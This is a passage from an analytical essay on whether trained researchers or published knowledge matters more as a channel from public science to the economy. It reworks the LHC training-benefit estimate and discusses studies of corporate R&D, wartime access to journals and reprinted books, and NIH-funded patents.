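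Radio astronomy shows the value of training more clearly, because nobody can sell a finding about a distant galaxy, but students still have to build sensitive receivers and extract faint signals from noisy data. In *Spin-Off from Basic Science*, written before their reviews of the seven channels, John Irvine and Ben Martin studied British radio astronomy and named the training of manpower, along with technological spin-off, as one of the chief economic effects of basic research. They were therefore making the argument about training early on, and for a science without applications.

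Counting practising astronomers is a poor way to measure how useful training in astronomy is in other fields. A National Academies survey estimated that the United States had about 3,000 practising astronomers with doctorates in 1979, and found them under-represented in industry compared with physicists and with scientists generally. But because it counted only practising astronomers, the survey would have missed anyone who trained as an astronomer and then joined a computer company. Linked payroll records avoid this problem because they start with everyone a university trained.

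### Pricing the training at the Large Hadron Collider

Particle physics is also remote from application, but unlike radio astronomy, it has a published estimate in euros of what the training is worth. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) between 1993 and 2008. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012, and nobody knows whether the discovery will ever have a practical use.

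Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, tried to measure the collider's benefits in the same units as its costs, which Martin and Tang had thought impossible for basic research. They covered 1993 to 2025 and converted all amounts to 2013 values at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, so that €100 due in ten years counts as about €74 today. On this basis, the collider cost €13.5 billion, excluding the scientists' pay, and its benefits came to €16.4 billion, a net gain of €2.9 billion. The largest benefit was the training of students and postdocs, at €5.5 billion.

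To get this figure, Florio and colleagues first counted the trainees. CERN's records cover everyone who trained there, including people who had nothing to do with the LHC, so the team assigned only part of each year's intake to it, from 30 per cent in the mid-1990s to 85 per cent from 2008. This gave about 36,800 people, 19,400 of them students and 17,400 postdocs. They left out summer schools and short courses.

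They then needed to know how much more these people would earn because of the LHC. The best method would have been to compare former LHC students with similar physicists who had trained elsewhere, but most of the trainees had arrived after 2008 and had hardly begun their careers. Instead they asked 384 current and former LHC students and postdocs from 52 countries how much the LHC had raised, or would raise, their salaries. On average, those who already had jobs put the increase at 9.3 per cent.

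Florio and colleagues added 2.5 percentage points to their estimate of the pay premium to account for people whom the LHC had led into better-paid work, bringing the total to 11.8 per cent. About 14 per cent of the former students they surveyed had gone into industry or other jobs outside research, which paid between 13 and 18 per cent more than research.

The final step was to apply the premium to average American salaries for four kinds of employer, with salaries rising with experience over a 40-year career. The last trainees finish in 2025, so they will add to the benefit until 2065.

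A simplified version of the sum gives the same total. Suppose that every trainee starts work in 2013 and earns the same salary for 40 years. At 3 per cent, €1 a year for 40 years is worth (1 − 1.03⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.03, or about €23.1 today. An average salary of about €55,000 then gives the published figure. (The salary is worked backwards from that figure and does not appear in the paper.)

| Step | Calculation | Result |
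|---|---|---|
| Extra pay per trainee per year | 11.8% of €55,000 | about €6,500 |
| Value today of 40 years of extra pay | €6,500 × 23.1 | about €150,000 |
| Value for all trainees | €150,000 × 36,800 | about €5.5 billion |
| Share of all benefits | €5.5 billion ÷ €16.4 billion | 34% |
| Share of the cost | €5.5 billion ÷ €13.5 billion | 41% |

The result depends a good deal on the discount rate because most of the extra pay comes decades later. At 5 per cent, the same 40 years of extra pay would be worth about €111,000 per trainee instead of €150,000.

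Training is the largest item on the list, but that doesn't show that trained people are the largest channel, because the list leaves out most of what the other channels might be worth. Florio and colleagues set the value of any future use of the LHC's discoveries at zero, because nobody can estimate it. They also assumed that the papers by LHC scientists were worth exactly what the scientists' time had cost, so the two cancelled out. That left €277 million for papers, mostly for the benefit to other scientists who cited them. Training comes out at 20 times the value of papers because of how they set up the calculation, and the ratio doesn't measure how much people outside physics will gain from either.

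Even among the items on the list, training is only narrowly the largest. Benefits to suppliers and to users of CERN's software came to about €5.3 billion, and about 62 per cent of that came from two free programs. ROOT, which physicists wrote to analyse collisions, also has users in finance, and GEANT4 helps medical researchers simulate how radiation damages DNA. Software that anyone can download and run is codified knowledge, so its value of over €3 billion is hard to reconcile with the claim that people are nearly the only channel.

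### If half the premium is selection

The weakest number in the calculation is the 9.3 per cent. According to *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015), a commentary on the work, the purpose was to compare the earnings of former LHC students with what they would have earned anyway. Nobody observed the second amount, so the survey asked them to guess it.

People who win places at CERN are unlikely to be average physics students, which creates a selection problem. A former LHC student who compares her salary with her classmates' may credit the LHC with a difference that comes from her own ability. She may also overrate an experience that took several years of her life.

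Current and former students gave very similar answers, which encouraged Florio and colleagues, who took this as a sign that information about salaries is widely shared in a small international community. They may be right, but a small community can just as easily share a mistaken belief. If students learn what to expect from former students, the two groups will agree whether or not either is right.

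Suppose that half of the 11.8 per cent premium reflects the kind of person who goes to CERN rather than their training. The premium from training is then 5.9 per cent, and the training benefit, which is proportional to it, falls from €5.5 billion to €2.75 billion. Total benefits fall to €13.65 billion, training's share of them falls from 34 to 20 per cent, and the net gain from the whole collider falls from €2.9 billion to €0.15 billion. Florio and colleagues put the chance of a loss at less than 9 per cent, but with half the premium it would be close to 50 per cent.

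The next table applies some other assumptions to the published figures and changes nothing else.

| Assumption | Premium | Training benefit | Share of all benefits | Net gain from the LHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 11.8% | €5.5bn | 34% | €2.9bn |
| Half of the self-reported 9.3% is selection | 7.15% | €3.3bn | 23% | €0.7bn |
| Half of the whole premium is selection | 5.9% | €2.75bn | 20% | €0.15bn |
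| The premium is only 2% | 2% | €0.9bn | 8% | −€1.7bn |
| All of the premium is selection | 0% | 0 | 0% | −€2.6bn |

The collider breaks even when selection accounts for about 53 per cent of the premium. Training stops being the largest benefit long before that point. If selection accounts for half the premium, training is worth less than the €5.3 billion of technology benefits, and less than the €3.2 billion that Florio and colleagues estimated taxpayers would pay just to know that the discoveries had been made.

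Other estimates of the premium do not remove the difficulty. In *A "LHC Premium" for Early Career Researchers?* (2016), which is part of the same line of research and was partly supported by a CERN grant, 318 current and former students put the premium at between 5 and 12 per cent of future salary, again based on their own perceptions. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), for a proposed new collider at CERN, gives a range of 2 to 10 per cent of lifetime salary for an average stay of 3.78 years, based on earlier studies and a further survey of about 2,600 people. The lower end is well below the 9.3 per cent in the LHC calculation. The 2 per cent row in the table shows how such a figure would have changed the LHC result, though the new collider would have different trainees and costs.

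The true share of selection is unknown and might be a tenth, half or nine tenths. Florio and colleagues describe their approach as conservative. It is conservative about the value of discoveries, which they set at zero, but not about training, because they made no allowance for selection.

Unlike the pay figures in the American studies, the premium roughly compares people who trained at the LHC with physicists who trained elsewhere, because the survey asked about the LHC in particular. That makes it more useful to a funder choosing between two research projects, since either project would train somebody. The different comparison group also explains why the premium is small compared with the gap between people with doctorates and ordinary workers in the American records.

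### What pay leaves out

Even an earnings premium free of selection effects would be an imperfect measure of what training is worth to society. Zolas and colleagues noted this limitation of their earnings data, especially for people still learning, such as postdocs.

Pay leaves out spillovers, the benefits that go to other people. Researchers may also accept lower pay because they enjoy the work, and Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that people with research training value the chance to do research. A postdoc paid $36,130 may produce work worth far more than that to society. If so, wages understate the value of training, most of all in jobs where people produce knowledge that others can use freely.

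Pay can also overstate the value of training. A physicist who joins a trading firm may earn part of her salary from profits made at other traders' expense, which add nothing to society's wealth. Florio and colleagues listed reputation along with skill among the sources of the LHC premium. If employers pay more for a CV with CERN on it because it shows that the person was already good, the LHC has helped them pick the right candidate, which is useful, but it has not improved the candidate. They also count it as a gain, in their 2.5 points for better-paid jobs, whenever someone leaves research for a job that pays more, although society may lose the free benefits of the research she would have done.

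The main corrections can go into one formula. Let P be the value of the premium at face value, s the share of it that reflects selection, and k the benefit to other people for each euro by which training really raised the trainee's pay. The value of the training to society is then

P × (1 − s) × (1 + k).

The published LHC calculation sets both s, the share of the premium due to selection, and k, the spillover to other people per euro of the remaining premium, to zero. If half the premium is selection and each remaining euro brings another euro to somebody else, the two corrections cancel and the result is still €5.5 billion. If 80 per cent is selection, spillovers would have to be worth about €1.40 per remaining euro for the collider to break even. The survey measured neither s nor k, so people who accept every figure in the paper can still disagree about whether the training paid for itself.

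The two corrections also matter differently to a government. Since trainees collect the higher pay themselves, the case for public money rests mainly on k, which does not appear in payroll and tax records. Some of k goes to employers, who presumably expect a new researcher to be worth more to them than she costs.

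## Which matters more to firms: papers, PhD graduates or patents?

To judge which matters more to firms, we need to know what they do when universities produce more papers, PhD graduates or patents in the firms' fields. Salaries do not show what an employer gains from a PhD graduate, or whether the papers from the same grant were worth more.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that American listed companies do more research when there are more relevant PhD graduates, less when there are more relevant university patents, and about the same amount when there are more relevant papers. Few studies bear so directly on the claim that trained people are the largest channel from public research to companies.

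### Deciding which graduates matter to which company

The team started with 4,520 companies that were publicly traded at some time between 1980 and 2015, reported spending on research and development (R&D) in at least one year and held at least one patent. They used each company's first five-year period only to find out what it worked on, which left 3,372 companies and the years 1986 to 2015. For each year they counted the company's new patents, its scientific papers, its R&D spending and its employees listed in *American Men & Women of Science*, a directory of eminent researchers. A few very large companies raised the means to 28 patents and 16 papers a year, while the medians were one patent and no papers.

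The researchers matched papers to companies by field, sorting research from universities and other non-commercial institutions into 25 broad fields, such as chemical sciences or mechanical engineering. If a company had published 60 per cent of its own papers in chemistry and 40 per cent in materials over the previous five years, they credited it with 60 per cent of each year's new chemistry papers and 40 per cent of the materials papers. Older papers stayed in the total but lost 15 per cent of their weight each year. The researchers matched university patents in the same way, using the company's own patents and the much narrower classes of the patent system.

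Patents seldom cite dissertations, so the team compared texts to estimate each company's supply of relevant graduates. They collected the abstracts of 771,023 American dissertations in science and engineering and 1.35 million company patents. SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers, turned each abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for abstracts on similar subjects. For every patent, the team kept the 1,000 most similar dissertations finished within a year of it. A company's supply of relevant graduates was the number of dissertations that matched any of its patents in a five-year period, with closer matches counting for more.

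One of the matches was Arifur Rahman, who finished a doctorate at MIT in 2000 on the wiring inside integrated circuits. His dissertation was among the 1,000 closest to fifteen patents that the chip-maker Lattice received between 2000 and 2002. None of those patents cited it, but Lattice hired him in 2001, and he later earned patents for Lattice, Intel and other chip companies.

### Committee seats as an experiment

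Simply comparing these counts would mislead. When a technology takes off, students write dissertations about it and companies patent it, so the two would rise together even if no company ever hired a graduate. The team therefore looked for changes in university research that came from Congress and had nothing to do with technology.

One House and one Senate appropriations subcommittee draw up the spending plan for each federal agency that funds research. The team calculated the shares of seats on these subcommittees held by the majority party and by Democrats from 1977 to 2016. They reasoned that a party with a narrow majority has to win over the other side by funding some of its priorities, which raises budgets, and that Democrats favour more spending. Neither share should depend on whether some technology is about to take off.

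They predicted each agency's research budget from these two shares and a time trend, then traced the predicted money to companies. For papers and patents, they used the agencies that fund each field and the share of the company's work in that field. For graduates, they used the agencies that had funded each student's supervisor and the budgets predicted for when the student started, five years before finishing. A drug company whose patents resemble dissertations from laboratories that the National Institutes of Health supports should therefore find more relevant graduates some years after the health subcommittees become more evenly balanced. The estimates use only the changes in papers, graduates and patents that go with these predicted budgets, an outside source of variation that economists call an instrument.

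The politics is a weak part of the design. A time trend alone accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in agency budgets, and adding both committee measures raised this to about 4 per cent. The majority's share of seats had a statistically significant effect, but the Democrats' share did not. Predicted funding is still closely correlated with the counts of papers, graduates and patents, probably because it depends so much on each company's record of what it used to work on. Companies do not choose their subjects at random. The team compared each company with itself over time and allowed for its past R&D, which deals with lasting differences between companies but not with changes such as a company's move into a growing field.

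### More graduates, more research

Arora and colleagues included university papers, dissertations and patents in the same calculation. They reported the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in relevant dissertations or patents. The table shows their percentages beside a recalculation.

| Company outcome | More dissertations, as reported | More dissertations, recalculated | More university patents, as reported | More university patents, recalculated |
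|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | +53% | +38% | −51% | −25% |
| Scientific papers | +22% | +15% | −33% | −17% |
| Eminent scientists employed | +9% | +5% | −8% | −4% |
| R&D spending | +33% | +22% | −38% | −19% |

The recalculation is needed because one standard deviation is a very large step. The average company had 6,413 relevant dissertations and the standard deviation was 9,709, so the step means two and a half times as many graduates. Over the thirty years, the average rose by only about 4,000. Arora and colleagues extended the slope at the average in a straight line over the full step. But they had estimated a relationship between logarithms, in which each extra thousand graduates adds less than the thousand before. On that curve, the step multiplies a company's number of patents (plus one, to allow for zeros) by 2.51 to the power 0.338, or about 1.37. The same step in university patents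 multiplies it by 2.92 to the power −0.256, or about 0.76.

The directions of the effects do not change, and 10 per cent more relevant graduates still gives a company about 3 per cent more patents. The sizes are less certain. Switching to a statistical model that handles companies with no patents differently roughly tripled the estimated effect of graduates on patents. Leaving out the instrument and looking at graduates alone gave an effect only about a ninth as large. This is odd, because if booming technologies were inflating the simple comparison, correcting for them should have made the effect smaller. Errors in counting relevant graduates could explain the difference, since they tend to shrink simple estimates, but so could a fault in the instrument.

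More papers in a company's fields had no detectable effect on its patents, its own papers or its R&D spending, and a very small positive effect on the number of eminent scientists it employed.

Between 1986 and 2015, the number of university patents relevant to an average company rose about thirtyfold, while the number of relevant dissertations rose by about 70 per cent. Arora and colleagues estimated that, taken together, this growth in university science cut the companies' patenting by about 1.5 per cent a year. University patents also lowered the companies' market value, which the team took as a sign that start-ups were using the inventions to compete with them. If so, the loss to established companies may be a gain to the start-ups and their customers. The fall in patenting therefore does not show that university inventions harm society, or that they are a smaller benefit of research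 than trained people.

Graduates did not clearly raise the companies' market value either. Arora and colleagues write in their introduction that more graduates increase profits, but their main estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero and became significant only with a different instrument. In their model, companies benefit from having more graduates available because graduates become cheaper to hire. Some of the companies' gain would then come out of researchers' salaries, so society would gain less than the companies do.

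The effects also differed between companies. The team defined frontier companies as the tenth of companies with the most novel patents in a given year. These had about 240 patents a year, and the others about 5. At frontier companies, 10 per cent more relevant graduates raised patenting by about 3.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent elsewhere, while university patents made almost no difference. The gains from hiring were larger at companies that already had many researchers, which fits the idea that a new PhD needs colleagues and equipment, although the theory of absorptive capacity might suggest that companies with few researchers would gain the most. The comparison is imperfect because a company that has a good year for patents is more likely to qualify as a frontier company that year, and patents are also the outcome.

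### Dissertations are documents too

The study compares papers with people, but the team counted documents in both cases. They treated a graduate as relevant to a company if the abstract of the graduate's dissertation resembled the company's patents, whether or not the company had hired the graduate. Anyone can obtain a dissertation, and many students publish theirs as papers. Rahman's came out in a journal in 2001, and more than a hundred later patents cited it, including patents from IBM, Seagate and Texas Instruments. Lattice hired Rahman, but the other companies seem to have benefited from his paper.

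The team tried to separate the effect of graduates from the effect of the research that came with them. American federal laboratories publish research but do not award doctorates, so the team replaced university patents with federal laboratories' papers that patents had cited. The estimates hardly changed, and graduates still raised patenting. The results were also similar when the team left out papers by PhD students, and when it left out papers by supervisors. This is reasonable evidence that university patents and graduates have separate effects, but it does not show that the graduates' effect comes from hiring them.

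The team's matching of dissertations also favoured a positive result. A company with one patent can match at most 1,000 dissertations, whereas a company with fifty can match up to 50,000. The number of relevant graduates therefore depends on how much the company patents, which is the outcome it is used to explain. Using the count from an earlier period helps, but companies that patent heavily in one period usually do so in the next, and the instrument relies on the same matches. Relevant graduates were strongly correlated with a company's accumulated R&D (0.62), while relevant papers (0.16) and university patents (0.04) were not.

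Arora and colleagues also counted graduates in two other ways, by field and by patents' citations of published dissertations, neither of which grows with the number of a company's patents. With both, more graduates still raised patenting, by about as much as before or somewhat more. So text matching alone does not explain the positive effect of graduates.

With these other counts, however, papers also had an effect. A 10 per cent increase in relevant papers raised a company's patents by about 0.5 or 0.6 per cent, which was statistically significant, while the same increase in graduates raised them by 3 or 4 per cent.

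Papers were also matched to companies more crudely than PhD graduates or patents were. One of the 25 fields is "physical sciences and astronomy", so a chip-maker that published in physics got credit for papers on galaxies. The instrument cannot correct this because it uses the same fields. More than a third of the companies never published anything, so the team could not credit them with any relevant papers. Restricting the analysis to companies that did publish did not change the results, but that check still used the broad fields.

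The team identified the papers closest to technology as those that patents cite, but treated them as a broader measure of inventions rather than as papers. These papers reduced companies' patenting, much as university patents did. The choice is defensible, because a citation in a patent suggests that somebody has already turned the paper into an invention. But it means that the finding about papers describes papers in a field generally, and some of the most useful ones may have very different effects.

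Finally, the sample covers only companies on the stock market, so it leaves out start-ups and with them most of the companies that might be best at using papers. Established firms do more than three quarters of business R&D in America, but start-ups' patents are cited more. *Fact of the Week* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, summarises a study by Julian Kolev and colleagues of patents filed around 25 leading research universities. Start-ups' patents received on average 20 per cent more citations in their first five years than comparable patents from established firms. Arora and colleagues suggest that start-ups and other private companies capture whatever value papers create. Arora and colleagues also left out dissertations in the social sciences and humanities, so their result does not extend to people trained in those subjects.

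### The published version and the headlines

The working paper had not been peer reviewed when the press found it early in 2024. The Economist's *Universities are failing to boost economic growth* added that the old, big-business model of science had worked better than the new, university-led one. In *Universities 'failing to boost growth'?* (2024), Ashish Arora told Times Higher Education that the headline was "probably overly dramatic". He said university research had grown a great deal without a matching rise in productivity, but the direction of any causal relationship was unsettled, and one could "just as easily" have blamed companies' own R&D, which had also grown. He added that even abstract university research has a positive effect in the life sciences.

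Others drew the opposite lesson, that only people matter. *Stop valorizing public research*, a trade-press column in Bits&Chips, said that training people was the only positive effect of universities, which extends a finding about established companies to the whole economy. The economist Alex Tabarrok, at Marginal Revolution, compared scientific papers to the recipe book that the chef Thomas Keller wrote about his restaurant, the French Laundry. Publishing the recipes did not put the restaurant out of business. Tabarrok wrote that if you don't move the heads, the ideas often don't move either. The comparison suits tacit knowledge well, but a restaurant also sells its location, staff and name, which a rival could not get from a better cookbook.

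In slides for a May 2024 webinar, also titled *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) addressed the objection that papers take time to have an effect. They found no effect after three, five or ten years, or when they counted only Nobel Prize-winning papers and papers citing them. But they ran these checks without the instrument, which had greatly changed their other estimates, and ten years is short for research whose benefits can take decades. They suggested, labelling it speculation, that papers may be too abstract to use until a university or start-up has developed them, or that companies may have lost the ability to use them by giving up their own research.

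A revised version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, has since passed peer review. Tulane University, where Larisa Cioaca now works, announced its acceptance by the journal *Management Science* on 30 April 2026 (*Research Notes*, 2026). In the 2023 abstract, advances in abstract knowledge "elicit little or no response". In the new one, university publications "elicit little direct contemporaneous response on average". The new wording leaves room for effects that are indirect, slow or limited to some companies, and the abstract also describes stronger effects in the life sciences and near the technological frontier. The findings on graduates and patents are the same in both versions: graduates raise innovation, and university patents replace companies' own.

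The new abstract gives no percentages, so it does not show whether the estimates have moved. When the team used actual budgets as a check on the predicted ones in 2023, the effect of graduates on patents was 35 per cent, compared with 53 per cent in the main analysis. The published effects may be closer to the smaller figure, because the new abstract attributes the results to shifts in federal agencies' R&D budgets and does not mention subcommittees. But the published article cites work on party politics and budgets, so the subcommittees probably still feature in it. Unlike the working paper, it also cites several articles on the pitfalls of this type of instrument and of taking logarithms of data with many zeros.

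The emphasis on life sciences is slightly surprising given the 2023 numbers. Papers had a larger effect on the publications of life-science companies than on those of companies in other industries, but only because the effect elsewhere was slightly negative. For life-science companies, 10 per cent more relevant papers led to about 0.06 per cent more company papers, which is close to nothing, and the effect on patents was about the same. The new version must either contain stronger evidence or rely on this difference between industries.

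Given these doubts, the study supports the moderate version of the claim only within narrow limits. For established American companies, more graduates probably do more for innovation than more papers. The study does not compare the value of graduates and papers to society. It also does not support the claim that people are nearly the only channel, because university patents, which are codified knowledge, had effects almost as large as those of graduates.

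### Asking research managers

Older studies asked companies what they use. Mansfield's surveys found that about a tenth of innovations depended on recent academic research. Economists at Yale asked American research managers about the sources of new technology, and Klevorick, Levin, Nelson and Winter published an analysis of the answers in 1995. Arora and colleagues read this literature as suggesting that university research has limited direct value for companies.

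Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002), in *Links and Impacts*, took a more favourable view of public research, based on a Carnegie Mellon University survey of American manufacturers. Firms got ideas for new projects from public research about as often as they used it to finish existing ones, and it mattered most to large firms and start-ups. Cohen said in the publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector* (2002), that its contribution "is pervasive and matters a great deal". The paper's abstract lists the key channels as published papers and reports, public conferences and meetings, informal exchange of information, and consulting, but not the hiring of graduates.

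The survey by Cohen and colleagues supports the view that knowledge reaches firms through people, but not that training is what makes those people valuable to firms. The managers named papers and not graduates, which appears to contradict the econometric result and conflicts with the studies that Martin and Tang cited for the view that firms benefit most from recruitment. But the other three of the four channels listed depend on people talking to each other, and those people are mostly established researchers who stay in their university posts. A funder who took the survey literally would pay professors to attend conferences and do consulting.

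The survey and the regressions may differ partly because a firm's rivals can use the same papers. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi attribute the small private return from using public science to this, and found the return especially small in crowded technical fields. A manager may truthfully rate papers as essential even when they give her company no advantage over competitors, who can read the same journals but cannot employ the same graduates at once.

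Managers may also fail to notice what graduates contribute. A company may hire a chemist who spends the next twenty years reading papers, judging them and putting them to use. If asked where a project's ideas came from, her manager will probably mention the paper she brought to the meeting, not the doctorate that taught her to read it. Kim, Lee and Marschke's *The Influence of University Research on Industrial Innovation* found in patent records that companies made steadily more use of inventors with university research experience between 1985 and 1997, across the economy and in both pharmaceuticals and semiconductors.

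The two methods also measure different things, since a survey measures how much a company relies on papers and a regression estimates the effect of having more of them. A company can rely heavily on papers without benefiting much from more. Its researchers may use the literature every day but already have far more than they can read, in which case 10 per cent more papers would change very little, while 10 per cent more people able to read them might change a good deal. The regression is therefore more useful to a funder deciding how to spend a little more money. But it cannot show what would happen if the supply of papers stopped, and neither can a survey of managers who have never had to work without them.

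## What do published results achieve without the people who wrote them?

When a chemist emigrates or an eminent biologist dies, their papers remain available, so studies of such events measure what people add. Measuring what published work adds requires cases where access to it changes while the people stay put. Both world wars created such cases. The First cut scientists off from research in enemy countries for about a decade, and during the Second, American publishers reprinted German science books at lower prices.

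### Cut off from enemy science

Before 1914, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, calculated these delays from the stamps librarians put on each issue when it arrived. The journal still took about 100 days in the early 1920s, when Allied scientists were boycotting colleagues from Germany and its wartime allies. Deliveries were almost back to normal by 1927. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it.

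On each side of the war, the share of scientists' references that went to recent enemy research soon fell by about 85 per cent, compared with references to research from home. Iaria and colleagues concluded that most scientists had not seen the new papers, rather than refused to cite them out of hostility, because scientists kept citing what the enemy had published before the war.

To measure the harm this did, the team compared fields that had depended on enemy research to different degrees. They looked at citations to frontier research, meaning papers that ended up among the 1 per cent most cited in their field. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to such research went to papers from future enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. The team then followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, counting their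 papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930.

After 1914, the biochemists each published about 0.15 fewer papers a year, or 33 per cent fewer, than they would have if their output had kept pace with the biologists'. The output of Italian physicists, who had been among the most dependent on enemy research, fell 55 per cent relative to that of scientists in a field that had relied only on its own country's frontier research. These trained scientists still had their posts and skills, and many were far from the fighting.

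The chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, always tiny, also fell almost to zero in fields like American biochemistry. Iaria and colleagues counted the new words that scientists introduced in paper titles, such as "isotope" and "superconductor", and searched for them in American patents granted 15 to 30 years later. Scientists who had depended on enemy research introduced fewer new words, and fewer that inventors later used, although these effects were smaller (0.07 and 0.05 standard deviations for American biochemists compared with biologists).

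The team tried to rule out the other obvious ways the war could have disrupted research. The result held when they left out chemists, whom both sides had recruited to develop poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They matched more than 6,500 obituaries to the scientists in their data and found that those who had depended on foreign research were no more likely to die than the others. They also compared fields within the same group of allied countries in the same year. Before 1914, the fields that depended on enemy research had been gaining on the others, so an earlier decline can't explain the fall.

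The war also cut scientists off from meetings as well as journals. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, organisers barred German scientists from every international conference in 1919 and from about half of them as late as 1925. The loss of output therefore reflects lost conversations as well as lost access to papers. Job changes probably explain little of it, because only about 1 per cent of scientists had moved between the two sides in the fourteen years before the war.

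Two other results are hard to explain if journals were all that mattered. Scientists who had depended on research from friendly foreign countries also lost output, about half as much as those who had depended on enemy research. That loss was not statistically significant, but on the main measure neither was the difference between the two losses. And the output of scientists who had depended on enemy research had not recovered by 1930, although German journals were arriving almost on time again by 1927. These scientists may have fallen too far behind to catch up, or lost contacts that a journal subscription could not replace.

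Iaria and colleagues wrote that open access to journals would help, but that recognising frontier research takes skills that are hard to develop without guidance from leading scientists. They recommended good PhD programmes and visits to the best centres. They also reported that the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half, and took this as a sign that good scientists make better use of good papers. That inference depends on counting absolute losses, because the less productive half had published so little before the war that they lost more in proportion.

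Even with these doubts, the study is strong evidence against the claim that trained people are nearly the only channel. If skilled scientists' output can fall by a third when they lose access to other people's new results, then those results mattered a great deal to their work.

### German books at lower prices

The Second World War provides a cleaner test, because the price of a set of books changed. In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights and began to sell American publishers six-month licences to reprint German science books. The publishers printed exact copies in German, which most American scientists could read. Biasi and Moser (2017), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, studied 283 of these books in chemistry and mathematics. On average they cost 25 per cent less than before. The largest saving was on Beilstein's multi-volume handbook of organic chemistry,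 whose price fell from $2,000 to $400.

American science grew quickly after the war, so a simple count of citations before and after 1942 would mislead. Biasi and Moser instead compared citations by authors writing in English, most of whom worked in America and could buy the reprints, with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages. They then made the same comparison for Swiss books in the same fields. The Swiss also wrote mainly in German, but their country was neutral, so the Americans could not seize their copyrights. Together, the two comparisons showed that the reprinted books gained about 0.2 English-language citations a year each, a 67 per cent increase on the previous average of 0.3. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021), a summary of the version that later appeared in one of its journals, gives the same figure.

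The reprinted books seem to have increased research by reaching more places. By 1956 libraries at Ohio State, Oregon and Virginia held many of the reprints, while the Swiss books remained concentrated in two wealthy libraries, in Chicago and at Yale. Biasi and Moser checked the lending cards of 127 reprinted books in the Stanford library and found that readers had borrowed only two of them before 1942. According to the abstract of the 2021 version of *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, the extra research came from scientists at less affluent institutions.

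The reprints probably made the books easier to get as well as cheaper. In 1941 the American government had forbidden payments to Germany, and Germany had forbidden its publishers to ship new orders. Each reprint put several hundred new copies into a country that could not otherwise get them. This matters little for judging what published knowledge is worth, but a 25 per cent discount on books today might therefore have much less effect.

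A citation is also a weak measure of benefit, because an author may cite whichever textbook is nearby. Biasi and Moser therefore looked for other evidence that the books led to new work. After 1942, places within 25 miles of a library with reprinted mathematics books produced about 0.8 more mathematics PhDs a year than places further away. Before then, the nearby places had averaged fewer than 0.4 a year. The estimate is only marginally significant, and libraries did not buy books at random. If it is right, the books helped to train people, so even a count of PhDs includes some of the benefit of published knowledge.

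The number of patents that mentioned the reprinted books also rose, from 34 before 1942 to 200 afterwards. Biasi and Moser call this an increase of 15 per cent, but their figures per book and year, 0.005 before and 0.024 after, imply an almost fivefold rise. There is no Swiss comparison for patents, so part of the rise may reflect the growth of American industry.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of books with and without their authors comes from five of the mathematicians, including Richard Courant and John von Neumann, who emigrated to the United States. Their books averaged 0.75 citations in 1940 and 3.25 in 1953, while the average for books by authors who had not emigrated rose from 0.325 to 2. The émigrés' books gained more citations, as one would expect if having the author nearby helps. But citations to the other books grew faster in proportion, and removing the effect of the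 émigrés barely changed the overall result. Five mathematicians are too few to estimate how much an author's presence added, but the comparison shows that most of the growth did not depend on it.

### Private patents from public grants

Both wartime studies mainly measure the effect of published work on other scientists. The best evidence of its effect on companies comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research.

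The NIH may put money into fields where discoveries, and patents, are likely anyway, so comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would not show what the funding caused. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using the NIH's funding rules. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are almost the same quality as those just below it. If ten applications in an area of cancer research fall close to the cutoff, we would expect about five to get money. If seven do, the area has had a windfall of two grants that has little to do with its promise. The team used such windfalls to predict funding for each combination of disease, scientific approach and year.

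They then looked for the effect in patents by drug and biotechnology companies from 1980 to 2012. They traced grants to the papers those grants supported, and then to the patents that cited those papers, regardless of the disease or how long it took. They also counted patents on closely related subjects that cited no NIH-funded paper, because public money might have pushed companies out of an area, and citation counts alone would miss that.

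An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents there, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The estimate was similar in two other sources. It was 2.3 in the abstract of a 2015 working paper with the same title, and 3.1 in *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Half of the patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), a news report on related work by three members of the team, adds that basic and applied grants led to patents about equally often.

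Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat asked in 2025 what would have happened if the NIH had been 40 per cent smaller. They used priority scores to identify the grants that would not have been funded, then looked for links between those grants and recently approved drugs. More than half of the drugs had a patent citing research from at least one of the grants, though far fewer had a patent that credited one directly. This shows how widely drug companies draw on public science, but it doesn't show how many drugs would not exist, because someone else might have funded the same research.

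These results seem to contradict the finding by Arora and colleagues that more papers in a company's fields had no detectable effect on its patents. One reason may be that the NIH studies cover small biotechnology companies as well as large listed ones, in a field where patents and papers are unusually closely linked. Another is that the studies do not measure the effect of papers alone.

### One grant, two products

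Some students and postdocs funded by NIH grants later join drug companies and file patents there, often on subjects close to their old research. If a company hires a postdoc and patents something related to her NIH project, the 2.7 may include that patent even if it cites none of her papers. Azoulay and colleagues list training among the overlapping channels through which public research reaches companies.

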